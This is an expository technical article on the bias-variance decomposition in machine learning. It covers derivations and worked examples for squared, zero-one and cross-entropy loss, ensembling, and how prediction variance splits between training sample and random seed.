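# Bias-variance decomposition: measuring how much a learning algorithm's predictions depend on its training sample

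## Expected error, bias and variance: definitions and derivation

The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that splits a learning algorithm's expected squared error into three parts: noise in the labels, which no algorithm can remove; bias, the error of the algorithm's average prediction; and variance, the spread of its predictions around that average when the training sample changes. Statisticians were already discussing a tension between bias and variance in the early 1950s. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) brought the decomposition into machine learning, with neural networks as its main case.

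Someone who trains a model usually has one training sample, and so gets one predictor and one measured error. The decomposition concerns the learning algorithm's average error across all the training samples it could have received.

### A learning algorithm as a function of its sample

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is a label, such as the age of the person in it. An unknown probability distribution, the population, generates the pairs. The algorithm receives a training sample D, which consists of n pairs from the population, and returns a predictor, a rule that assigns a prediction to every possible input. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, writes the algorithm as a function from samples to predictors, and it pays to take this notation literally. D is random, so the predictor is random too, and so is its prediction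 at any particular x. Write f(x; D) for that prediction. (A neural network's prediction also depends on a seed, the random choices made during training itself, and an average over D below can stand for an average over both.)

The training error is the average squared difference between label and prediction over the n pairs in D. The test error is the expected squared difference on a fresh pair from the same population. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. In practice, people estimate the test error on a finite set of held-out examples. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn against treating this estimate as the test error itself, because a small test set is noisy, and repeated use of the same test data or a shift in the population can distort the estimate further.

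The word "overfitting" has at least two senses, and switching between them causes much confusion. In the first, overfitting is the gap between training and test error. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, use the word this way when they treat a large gap as the sign of overfitting. *What is overfitting?* (2021) describes this kind of gap as the concept people agree on most readily, and leaves the modeller to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, cites a 1997 paper by Efron and Tibshirani that defines the amount of overfitting as the test error minus the training error.

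In the second sense, overfitting means fitting the training sample so closely that test error gets worse. By Neal's definition, a predictor overfits if another predictor has higher training error but lower test error. A single model's training and test errors show whether there is a gap between them, but identifying overfitting in this sense requires comparing the model with another one.

"Overfitting" also has a third, looser sense. In the literature on "benign overfitting", it often means interpolation, which is fitting the training sample exactly, so that the training error is zero. Curth objects that interpolation describes only the training error, whereas "overfitting" already implies that performance suffered, and she prefers the term "benign interpolation". Her objection seems right. The word "gap" covers the first sense, so "overfitting" can be kept for the second.

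### Splitting the expected error

Fix an input x. Let t be the true expected label at x, which is the population average of y for that input. Let m be the mean prediction at x, which is the average of f(x; D) over all samples D. As a function of x, m is called the mean predictor. Write f for f(x; D), and E[...] for an average over both the sample D and a fresh label y. We want to decompose the expected squared error at x, E[(y − f)²].

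Start by adding and subtracting t inside the bracket:

y − f = (y − t) + (t − f)

Squaring and averaging gives

E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − t)²] + E[(t − f)²] + 2 E[(y − t)(t − f)]

The last term is zero. The fresh label y was not used in training, so at a fixed x it is independent of D and hence of f. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, E[y − t] times E[t − f], and E[y − t] is zero because t is by definition the average of y.

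Now treat the middle term the same way, this time adding and subtracting m:

t − f = (t − m) + (m − f)

E[(t − f)²] = (t − m)² + E[(m − f)²] + 2 (t − m) E[m − f]

Here t − m is a fixed number, the same for every sample, so it comes outside the average. What remains is E[m − f], which is zero because m is the average of f. Putting the pieces together:

E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − t)²] + (m − t)² + E[(f − m)²]

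The three terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Averaging each over x gives the same decomposition for the whole population.

The derivation assumes only that the averages are finite and that the test label is independent of the training sample. It does not require a linear model, normally distributed noise or a limit on the number of parameters, and it holds regardless of how accurate the algorithm is.

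For example, suppose that at some input the true mean label is 3 and the noise is 1. Two training samples are equally likely. Training on the first gives the prediction 2, and training on the second gives 6. The mean prediction is 4, so the bias is 1 and the squared bias is 1. Each prediction is 2 away from the mean, so the variance is 4. The expected error is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Calculating it directly gives the same result. The first predictor has error (2 − 3)² + 1 = 2 and the second has (6 − 3)² + 1 = 10, which average to 6.

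The product (f − m)(m − t) in the cross term is −2 for the first sample and +2 for the second, so the cross term vanishes only on average. This is why we can't read bias and variance off the error of one trained predictor. Someone who drew only the first sample would see an error of 2 and couldn't tell from it that the second sample would have produced an error of 10.

### Variance as disagreement between two predictors

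The variance has a second form that is often easier to measure. Draw two independent samples, D and D′, train on each, and call the predictions at the same input f and f′. Both have mean m, so

(f − f′)² = (f − m)² + (f′ − m)² − 2 (f − m)(f′ − m)

The first two terms on the right each average to the variance. The product averages to zero, since f and f′ are independent and each has mean m. Hence

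variance = ½ E[(f − f′)²]

In the example, two independent trainings give the same prediction half of the time, with a squared difference of 0, and different predictions the other half, with a squared difference of 16. The average is 8, and half of that is the variance, 4, as before. Duarte and colleagues describe high variance as retraining producing vastly different models, and the formula quantifies that difference in terms of predictions. The variance is zero if an algorithm's predictions do not depend on its training sample, and positive otherwise.

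The formula no longer contains m or the true label t, so an experimenter can estimate the variance from two trained models and a set of unlabelled inputs. Bias is harder to estimate because it depends on t, and noisy data provide only y. With a single noisy label per input, an experimenter can measure the sum of noise and squared bias, but cannot separate the two without further knowledge of the noise.

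This estimate requires the two training samples to be independent. If they share examples, as overlapping subsets of one dataset do, the product term no longer averages to zero. Shared examples usually shift both predictions in the same direction, so half the squared difference underestimates the true variance on average.

### The identity and the trade-off

The decomposition is often taught together with the bias-variance trade-off, the claim that whatever lowers either bias or variance raises the other. The simplest case that shows a trade-off has no inputs. An algorithm receives n = 4 labels from a population with mean 1 and variance 4, and must predict the next label. The sample mean has no bias, and its variance is 4/4 = 1. If the algorithm multiplies the sample mean by a factor c before predicting, the mean prediction becomes c, so the squared bias is (1 − c)² and the variance is c².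 The noise contributes 4 to the test error for every c.

| Factor c | Squared bias | Variance | Bias² + variance | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

The two error columns are averages over samples, and the identity holds in every row. Between c = 0 and c = 1, lowering c reduces variance but increases bias. Halving the sample mean introduces a little bias and removes three quarters of the variance, which halves the part of the error that depends on c. Above c = 1, lowering c reduces both bias and variance, as the move from 1.5 to 1 shows.

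The table also shows how the two senses of overfitting differ. The plain sample mean has a lower training error than the shrunken mean at c = 0.5 (3 against 3.5) and a higher test error (5 against 4.5), so it overfits on Neal's comparison. But the gap between test and training error is still 1 at c = 0.5, the best choice in this family, and it is 0 at c = 0 and 2 at c = 1, although those two predictors have the same test error.

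The best c depends on the true mean. It equals the squared true mean divided by the sum of the squared true mean and the variance of the sample mean, which here is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. Bandeira and colleagues derive the same kind of ratio, signal power over signal plus noise power, as the "Wiener gain" of signal processing. If the true mean were 3 instead of 1, halving the sample mean would give a squared bias of 2.25 and a variance of 0.25, for a total of 2.5, compared with 1 for the sample mean itself. Whether a given amount of shrinkage reduces the error therefore depends on the true mean, which is unknown. Bandeira and colleagues recount Charles Stein's result that when there are three or more means to estimate at once, a suitable shrinkage rule has a lower expected error than the ordinary estimate whatever the true values are.

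Writers often confuse the decomposition with the trade-off. Bandeira and colleagues, for example, call the trade-off "a fundamental identity" just before proving the decomposition. Curth distinguishes the two in a footnote, and Neal points out that error being the sum of two terms does not imply that one rises when the other falls. The sum implies only that if two algorithms have the same total error on the same problem, which is not guaranteed, the one with less bias has more variance.

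The trade-off is therefore an empirical claim about what happens when a setting varies within a family of algorithms and the sample size stays fixed. The evidence is good for many families. Neal lists demonstrations for the number of neighbours in nearest-neighbour prediction, the size of decision trees, the smoothing of splines, the degree of polynomials and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients). This evidence does not automatically extend to a new family or a new setting. The trade-off also does not describe what happens as samples grow, since Geman and colleagues note that any method which converges on the truth must drive both bias and variance to zero.

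### Fixed and random design

The derivation holds at any fixed x, but it doesn't specify which inputs to average over. In a random design, the inputs and labels are both drawn anew for each training sample and for the test pair. In a fixed design, only the labels vary. The algorithm trains on labels at n given inputs and is tested on fresh labels at the same inputs. An agricultural trial with set doses of fertiliser is close to a fixed design, while training an image classifier for use on new photographs is a random-design problem.

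Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, add an intermediate case in which the training inputs are random but the test inputs repeat them. They find that this case is basically identical to the fixed design for estimating prediction error, so the difference between fixed-X and random-X comes from new inputs at test time.

Geman and colleagues illustrate bias and variance with 100 fixed, equally spaced inputs, a smooth curve as the true mean, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 (variance 0.04). At one extreme, a predictor connects the observed points. It predicts the observed label at each training input, so its average prediction there is the true mean and its bias is zero. Its variance equals the noise variance, so its expected error on fresh labels at those inputs is 0.08, half from noise and half from variance. At the other extreme, a curve chosen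 without looking at the data has no variance but probably a large bias.

Curth points out that in a fixed design, every interpolating predictor returns the observed label at every test input, so all of them have the same expected error, twice the noise, however many parameters they have. If very large networks benefit from being larger than they need to be to fit their training data exactly, that benefit can therefore appear only at new inputs.

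The fixed design also makes it easy to see where the gap comes from. At a training input, the label that enters the training error is one that the algorithm has already used, so the first cross term in the derivation does not vanish. Rosset and Tibshirani give the resulting gap for a fixed design as

gap = (2/n) × the sum over training points of Cov(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where the covariance measures how far a training label pulls the prediction at its own input towards itself. In the shrinkage example each of the four covariances equals c, which gives the gap of 2c in the last column of the table.

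Curth uses k-nearest-neighbour prediction to show that the usual intuitions about bias and variance change when a predictor is evaluated at new inputs instead of training inputs. The predictor averages the labels of the k training inputs closest to x, and it is most flexible when k = 1. At a training input, the nearest neighbour is the point itself, so the bias is zero when k = 1. A larger k can then only add bias while it reduces variance, which is the textbook trade-off. At a new input, the nearest neighbour lies some distance away and generally has a different true mean label. The average position of several neighbours on different sides of x may be closer to x than any single neighbour is, so averaging their labels may reduce the bias, although curvature in the true function adds another error.

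Curth simulated this with a nonlinear function of five features, 100 training points, 100 new test points, and label noise with a standard deviation of 5. On the training inputs, bias rose and variance fell as k increased, which is the classical tradeoff. On the new inputs, bias was U-shaped in k, and both bias and variance fell from k = 1 to k = 10. Even with no label noise, an intermediate k gave the lowest error on new inputs.

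Part of this result depends on a convention for calculating bias. Curth, like Rosset and Tibshirani, calculates the bias with the training inputs held fixed, then averages the squared bias over different draws of those inputs. Geman and colleagues average the predictions over the whole sample first, inputs included. The totals agree, but some of what Curth counts as bias at k = 1 comes from changes in the training inputs and would count as variance for Geman and colleagues. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, average over whole samples and report the classical pattern for nearest neighbours on a synthetic problem of their own, with bias falling as k falls. So the claim that bias and variance fell together is less secure than the finding of U-shaped test error without any label noise, which does not depend on the convention.

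Rosset and Tibshirani proved that in least squares regression, neither bias nor variance, as they define them, is lower at new inputs than at the training inputs. But they found that in ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, a strong enough penalty makes the variance lower at new inputs.

### Approximation and estimation error

People often confuse the bias-variance decomposition with another way of splitting error in learning theory. This other split starts from a model class, the set of all predictors the algorithm can return, such as all straight lines or all settings of a network's weights. The approximation error is how much worse the best predictor in the class is than the best predictor of any kind. The estimation error is the additional error that arises because the algorithm has only a finite sample from which to find the best predictor in the class. If the algorithm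 also fails to minimise its training error, this adds a third term, the optimisation error.

Approximation error looks like bias and estimation error looks like variance, and Brown and Ali collected a number of publications that equate them. Their theorem gives the actual relation:

squared bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

The estimation error has two parts. The estimation bias is the test error of the mean predictor minus that of the best predictor in the class. The estimation variance is the expected test error of a predictor that minimises the training error, minus the test error of the mean predictor.

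The estimation bias can be negative because the mean predictor is an average of predictors from the class and need not belong to the class itself. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, predictors that split the inputs at one point and return one constant on each side. Averaging a stump that splits at 1.6 with one that splits at 2.1 gives a predictor with three levels, which no single stump can reproduce. In their illustration, this average fits the data better than any stump does.

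A modified version of the earlier number example shows the same thing. Let the class contain only the constants 2 and 6, let the algorithm return each of them half of the time, and change the true mean label to 4. Both constants are off by 2, so the approximation error is 2² = 4. The mean prediction is 4, so the bias is zero even though neither constant is close to the true mean label. The estimation bias is −4, which cancels the approximation error. Brown and Ali found the same pattern with regression trees on synthetic data, where the bias was zero beyond a depth of six but the approximation error was not.

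A low measured bias is therefore poor evidence that a model class contains the right answer. The two splits agree only in special cases, such as ordinary least squares when the fitted coefficients equal the best possible ones on average, because the estimation bias and the optimisation error are then both zero.

### The thesis of Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat

Neural networks were appealing in 1992 partly because they might learn difficult tasks from examples alone. Geman and colleagues thought that the decomposition showed a drawback of this approach: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." A learner flexible enough to approximate almost any relation between inputs and labels has only its data to rely on, so its predictions will depend heavily on the particular sample it receives unless that sample is very large. Building assumptions into the learner reduces the variance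 but introduces bias wherever the assumptions are wrong.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat judged the neural networks of the day largely inadequate for hard problems of perception. They thought faster hardware would not help, because the obstacle was the size of the training set that a flexible learner needs. They argued that finding the right built-in assumptions was a more fundamental problem than learning itself.

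The thesis implies that a network with a single hidden unit will usually be biased, because it can represent few functions. A network with enough hidden units can interpolate its sample, and they warned that this risks substantial variance. They allowed that stopping the training early might reduce the effect, and their own measurements were less clear-cut for networks than for nearest neighbours.

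The argument is weakest where it infers what an algorithm returns from what its model class contains. A large class allows different samples to lead to very different predictors but doesn't guarantee that they will. Many functions may fit a given sample exactly, and an algorithm that consistently picks similar ones could have low variance even if its class is enormous. Neal raises a related objection to the theory cited in support of the thesis. Most of that theory consists of upper bounds on error that grow with the number of parameters, and the actual variance can be far below such a bound. Only retraining wide networks on different samples can show whether their variance is high.

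## The decomposition for classification and cross-entropy loss

Much of the evidence on wide networks comes from classifiers, which assign each input to a class such as "cat" or "dog". People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, the fraction of inputs it gets wrong, and train it on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability it gives to the true class. The squared-loss derivation works because a square expands into two squares and a cross term that averages to zero. Neither the error rate nor cross-entropy expands this way. Cross-entropy still decomposes exactly if a different kind of average replaces the mean predictor. The error rate decomposes exactly only if bias or variance loses a property that it has under squared loss.

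### Zero-one loss

The error rate is the average of the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct class and 1 for a wrong one. The mean of several predicted classes is usually not a class, so the decomposition needs another central prediction. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Domingos, 2000) uses the "main prediction", the one with the lowest average loss against the trained models' predictions. This is the mean under squared loss and the most frequent class under zero-one loss. Under zero-one loss, the bias at an input is 0 if the main prediction matches the best possible prediction and 1 if it doesn't, and the variance is the fraction of models that disagree with the main prediction.

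Suppose that the only classes are cat and dog, that the labels have no noise, and that photographs A and B both show cats. Of the models trained on different samples, 60% classify A correctly and 40% classify B correctly.

| Photograph | Main prediction | Bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat (right) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
| B | dog (wrong) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The variance is 0.4 in both rows. A model that differs from the main prediction is wrong at A but right at B. Domingos proved that, with two classes, variance adds to the error where the main prediction is right and subtracts from it where the main prediction is wrong. A majority vote over many models would remove the variance at both photographs, lowering the error at A from 0.4 to 0 and raising it at B from 0.6 to 1. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023)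 proved that under zero-one loss the benefit of combining models depends on the true labels, whatever rule combines them.

Noise can also reduce the error. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the error at A rises from 0.4 to 0.42, but the error at B falls from 0.6 to 0.58. The error falls at B because most predictions there are wrong, and a wrong prediction matches a flipped label.

Domingos measured these cancellations by training decision trees on 100 resampled training sets for each of 30 datasets, treating the labels as noise-free. At a given tree depth, the variance on inputs with a wrong main prediction typically offset a large part of the variance on the other inputs. An intermediate depth gave the lowest error on only 10 datasets, and unlimited depth was best on 14. Domingos suggests that this tolerance for variance helps explain why unstable learners such as decision trees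 classify so well.

With more than two classes, a model that departs from a wrong main prediction may choose another wrong class. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) gives an example in which the label at some input is class 0 50% of the time, class 1 40% of the time and class 2 10% of the time. Two classifiers each choose class 1 half of the time, so both have a variance of 0.5. Always choosing class 1 would give an error of 0.6. The classifier whose other choices are mostly class 0 has an error of 0.59, and the one whose other choices are mostly class 2 has an error of 0.71. James therefore distinguishes the variance, which measures how much predictions differ, from the "variance effect", the change in error that those differences cause. The variance effects at photographs A and B are +0.4 and −0.4.

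Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, defined a decomposition whose terms always sum to the expected error and whose variance is never negative. For two classes, it amounts to coding the classes as 0 and 1 and applying the squared-loss identity. Photograph A then has a bias of 0.4² = 0.16 and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and photograph B has a bias of 0.36 and the same variance. However, the central prediction is now a fraction instead of a class. Domingos and James both object that the best possible classifier can have a positive bias under this definition. If 90% of the labels at an input are "cat", always predicting "cat" is optimal, but its bias is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

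Some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that 60% of models predict "cat". Their error is 0.4 if the label is "cat" and 0.6 if it is "dog". If the variance did not depend on the label, the bias would have to differ by 0.2 between the two cases. It can't if it is the zero-one loss of a single class, because that loss is always 0 or 1.

A reported zero-one variance is therefore hard to interpret without its definition. In a simulation with 26 classes, James found that one-nearest-neighbour classification had a variance of 24.8% under the definition he shares with Domingos, 16.0% under Kohavi and Wolpert's, and a variance effect of 7.9 percentage points. Rankings of classifiers may be more reliable than these magnitudes, since variance and variance effect were 99% correlated across the seven classifiers in that simulation.

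### Cross-entropy and the geometric mean

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303.

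The Kullback-Leibler divergence plays the role that squared distance played before. For two probability distributions p and q over the classes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero if the distributions p and q are equal and positive otherwise, and it generally differs from KL(q‖p). If p puts all its probability on the true class, KL(p‖q) is the cross-entropy loss of q.

Let q be the random prediction of a trained model at a fixed input, with E averaging over samples and seeds. The central prediction c is the normalised geometric mean of the predictions:

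cᵢ = exp(E[log qᵢ]) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all classes, so that the probabilities in c add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives E[log qᵢ] = log cᵢ + log Z. Substituting this into the average divergence from any distribution p gives

E[KL(p‖q)] = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log cᵢ − log Z = KL(p‖c) − log Z

This holds for every p, including c itself. Setting p = c makes the first term on the right zero, so −log Z = E[KL(c‖q)], and therefore

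E[KL(p‖q)] = KL(p‖c) + E[KL(c‖q)]

The terms on the right are the bias and the variance. Kim (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning*. If the label is random with class probabilities t, the expected cross-entropy is the sum of KL(t‖c), the variance, and a noise term equal to the entropy of the labels, −Σ tᵢ log tᵢ.

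For example, suppose there are two classes and two equally likely models, one giving the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their mean loss is (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204. The geometric mean for each class is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so Z = 0.6 and c gives each class a probability of 0.5. The bias is −log 0.5 = 0.693 and the variance is −log 0.6 = 0.511, which sum to the mean loss of 1.204.

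Cross-entropy also changes with differences in predicted probability that don't affect zero-one loss. Two models that give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both classify the input correctly, so their zero-one variance is 0, but their cross-entropy variance is 0.067.

### Averaging logits

The central prediction c is easy to compute in practice, because a network ensemble that averages logits predicts exactly c. A model's log-probability for class i is its logit for class i minus a normalising constant that is the same for every class. The mean log-probabilities over models therefore equal the mean logits minus a shared constant. Softmax gives the same output when every class's score shifts by the same amount, so applying it to the mean logits gives c. In the example above, the difference between the two classes' logits is 2.197 for one model and −2.197 for the other. The average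 is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

An infinite ensemble that averages logits has no variance and the same bias as a single model. Its loss is therefore lower than the average loss of its members by an amount equal to the variance.

Which variance this is depends on what differs between the ensemble's members. If every member has its own training sample and seed, the reduction in loss is the whole variance. If all members share one sample and differ only in their seeds, the reduction is the variance over seeds for that sample, and the ensemble's predictions still depend on the sample. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, proved that the variance from seeds and the variance from the sample add up to the total, as they do for squared loss. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the decomposition to language models by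 averaging over repeated outputs of one fixed model.

### Bregman divergences

Squared error and the Kullback-Leibler divergence both belong to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each member comes from a strictly convex function F:

D(y‖x) = F(y) − F(x) − ∇F(x)·(y − x)

The Bregman divergence is the height of F at y above the tangent to F at x. Taking F(x) = x² gives squared error, and taking F(p) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

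Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves that every loss in the family has an exact split into noise, bias and variance. Pfau first posted the note in 2013 and now stresses that the result was already known. The main step is short. For any fixed points s and c,

D(s‖q) − D(c‖q) = F(s) − F(c) − ∇F(q)·(s − c)

The random prediction q appears on the right-hand side only through ∇F(q). If c is the point whose gradient ∇F(c) equals the average of ∇F(q), then averaging turns the right-hand side into D(s‖c), so E[D(s‖q)] = D(s‖c) + E[D(c‖q)].

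The central prediction is the one at which the gradient of F equals the average of the gradients at the individual predictions. For squared error the gradient is 2q, so the central prediction is the ordinary mean. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence the gradient is log qᵢ + 1, so the central prediction comes from averaging log-probabilities. For every loss in the family, the central label is the ordinary mean of the labels.

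Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a split "clean" if the noise does not depend on the predictions, the variance does not depend on the labels, the bias depends only on the two centres, and the terms sum to the expected loss. He proved that, among continuous losses that are zero only when prediction and label are equal, only Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after an invertible change of variables have a clean split. This rules out absolute error, for example. Heskes concludes that zero-one loss cannot have a clean split either, which explains why each earlier attempt failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

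### Averaging probabilities

Many ensembles average their members' probabilities instead of their logits. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, both methods give 0.5. But if two equally likely models give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average probability is 0.7, while averaging the logits gives 0.75. The table compares the losses of infinite ensembles, rounded to three decimal places.

| True class | Mean loss of members | Loss, logits averaged | Saving | Loss, probabilities averaged | Saving |
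|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.399 | 0.288 | 0.112 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| B | 1.498 | 1.386 | 0.112 | 1.204 | 0.294 |

Averaging logits lowers the loss by 0.112, which is the variance, whichever class is true. Averaging probabilities also lowers the loss in both cases, but the amount depends on which class is true. An infinite ensemble has no variance, so its entire loss in this noise-free example is bias. Averaging probabilities raises the bias from 0.288 to 0.357 if A is true and lowers it from 1.386 to 1.204 if B is true.

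Gupta and colleagues proved in general that averaging logits leaves the bias unchanged and never increases the variance. They also proved that averaging probabilities never increases the cross-entropy variance but can raise or lower the bias. They then built ensembles of wide residual networks, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Both methods reduced the variance by similar amounts. Averaging probabilities also reduced the estimated bias, so it gave the lower loss on both datasets.

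The reduction in loss from averaging probabilities therefore does not measure cross-entropy variance. Wood and colleagues note that the exact decomposition requires the normalised geometric mean, but that this does not imply that the geometric mean predicts better than the ordinary mean. Earlier comparisons that they cite found that it can do better or worse.

### Estimating the cross-entropy variance

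For squared loss, half the squared difference between the predictions of two independently trained models is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured how variance changes with network width in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, but could not obtain an unbiased estimator for cross-entropy. They divided the training data into disjoint parts, trained a model on each part, and repeated this with new random divisions. They estimated c as the normalised geometric mean of all the resulting predictions, and the variance as the average divergence from this estimate to the individual predictions. They then subtracted the variance from the test loss to get the bias.

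This understates the variance and overstates the bias on average. The estimated centre is the point with the lowest average divergence to the models used to compute it, so on average those models are closer to it than to the true centre. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the true variance is 0.511. Two independently trained models make the same prediction half the time, giving a variance estimate of 0, and different predictions half the time, giving 0.511. The average estimate is 0.255, half the true value, and subtracting it from the mean loss of 1.204 gives a bias of 0.949 instead of 0.693.

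No fixed factor corrects the estimate in general, though doubling it would work in this example. If 90% of models assign the true class a probability of 0.9 and the other 10% assign it 0.1, the true variance is 0.166, but the doubled estimate averages 0.184.

Yang and colleagues added random divisions of the dataset until the estimated variance stopped changing. More divisions reduce the error but cannot remove it, because all the parts come from the same finite dataset and the estimated centre still depends on it.

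The problem is worse for an experimenter who has only one training sample and varies only the seed, because everything peculiar to that sample then counts as bias. Gupta and colleagues measured this effect by dividing CIFAR-10 into 50 training sets of 1,000 images, and separately into 20 sets of 2,500, to get reference values for the bias and variance at those sample sizes. Estimates from a single training set overstated the bias and understated the variance. Bootstrapping, which creates new training sets by drawing from the original one with replacement, came significantly closer but erred in the same direction.

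## Separating variance over training samples from variance over initialisations

To measure how much variance an experiment misses when it changes only the seed, we need to split the variance by source. This is complicated because the effect of a seed can depend on the training sample.

### How sample and seed determine a prediction

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, treat a trained network as a function of two independent random inputs, the training sample D and the seed R, which sets the randomness of the optimisation, such as the initial weights. Together, D and R determine the prediction at x, written f(x; D, R).

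The seed matters because the data usually do not determine every weight. Take a linear predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ that starts from random weights u₁ and u₂ and learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. Its only training example has input (1, 0) and label 3. The second weight does not affect the prediction for this example, so gradient descent leaves it at u₂. Training moves w₁ to 3, so the prediction at the new input (1, 1) is 3 + u₂. Neal and colleagues show that, in linear regression with more weights than training examples, gradient descent does not change the part of the initial weights that is orthogonal to the training inputs. If there are at least as many examples as weights, and the inputs vary in every direction, the solution is unique and does not depend on the initial weights.

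If the training example had input (0, 1) and label 3 instead, the prediction at (1, 1) would be 3 + u₁. So the sample determines which random initial weight still affects predictions after training, and the effects of sample and seed are not additive. The same can happen in deep networks because, although they are not linear, a large one can usually fit its sample with many different weight settings.

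A smaller example is easier to calculate with. Suppose there are two possible samples, d = +1 and d = −1, and two possible seeds, r = +1 and r = −1, all equally likely. At some input the prediction is

f = 2d + r + 3dr

| | Seed r = +1 | Seed r = −1 | Average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample d = +1 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Sample d = −1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Average over samples | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The mean prediction is 0 and the variance is (36 + 4 + 16 + 0)/4 = 14. The effect of the sample depends on the seed because of the term 3dr. Switching from d = −1 to d = +1 raises the prediction by 10 if r = +1 and lowers it by 2 if r = −1.

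### Two orders, two answers

Neal and colleagues wanted to measure the variance due to sampling while controlling for the seed. They defined it as the variance, over samples, of the prediction averaged over all seeds. They defined the variance due to optimisation as the variance over seeds for a fixed sample, averaged over samples. The two add up to the total:

Var(f) = Var_D(E_R[f]) + E_D[Var_R(f)]

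This is the law of total variance, and it follows from the same step as the bias-variance decomposition. Let g(D) be the average of f over seeds for a given sample, and m the overall mean. Then f − m = (f − g) + (g − m). The cross term vanishes because f − g averages to zero over seeds for every sample.

In the example, the averages over seeds are 2 and −2, so the first term is 4. For d = +1 the predictions 6 and −2 have a variance of 16, and for d = −1 the predictions −4 and 0 have a variance of 4, so the second term is the average of these variances, 10. The first term is the variance that an infinite ensemble over seeds would still have. People estimate the second term when they retrain on a fixed training set with several seeds.

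Neal and colleagues presented this as one of several ways to separate the two sources. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, pointed out that the law works equally well the other way round:

Var(f) = Var_R(E_D[f]) + E_R[Var_D(f)]

Now the averages over samples are 1 and −1, so the seed's term is 1. The variance over samples is 25 for r = +1 and 1 for r = −1, so the sample's term is 13.

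| Average taken first | Variance due to the sample | Variance due to the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over seeds | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Over samples | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Both calculations are correct, but they attribute 9 units of variance to different sources. These units exist only because the effect of one source depends on the other. The first order includes them in the seed's variance, and the second includes them in the sample's. Adlam and Pennington objected to the names "variance due to sampling" and "variance due to optimization" rather than to the mathematics. In the model they studied, the two orders attribute the same peak in test error to different sources.

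### The symmetric decomposition

Adlam and Pennington therefore gave the shared part a term of its own:

V_D = Var_D(E_R[f])

V_R = Var_R(E_D[f])

V_DR = Var(f) − V_D − V_R

V_D, V_R and V_DR are the data variance, the seed variance and the interaction variance, each averaged over test inputs. (Their notation uses P, for parameters, instead of R.) In the example, V_D = 4, V_R = 1 and V_DR = 14 − 4 − 1 = 9.

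One condition provably makes this split unique. For any set of sources, the variance that remains after averaging the prediction over all the other sources must equal the sum of the terms that involve only sources in the set. Choosing the sample alone gives V_D = 4, choosing the seed alone gives V_R = 1, and choosing both gives V_D + V_R + V_DR = 14, so the three equations determine all three terms. The figures from the law of total variance don't meet this condition, because they give the seed a share of 10, while averaging over samples leaves a variance of 1.

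The definition of V_DR as a remainder doesn't show that it can't be negative. For that, draw two independent samples D and D′ and two independent seeds R and R′. Adlam and Pennington showed that

V_DR = ¼ E[(f(D, R) − f(D′, R) − f(D, R′) + f(D′, R′))²]

The bracket is the effect of changing the sample under one seed minus the effect of the same change under another. In the example, it is 10 − (−2) = 12, up to sign, when both the samples and the seeds differ, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is zero. Its average square is therefore 144/4 = 36, and a quarter of that is 9.

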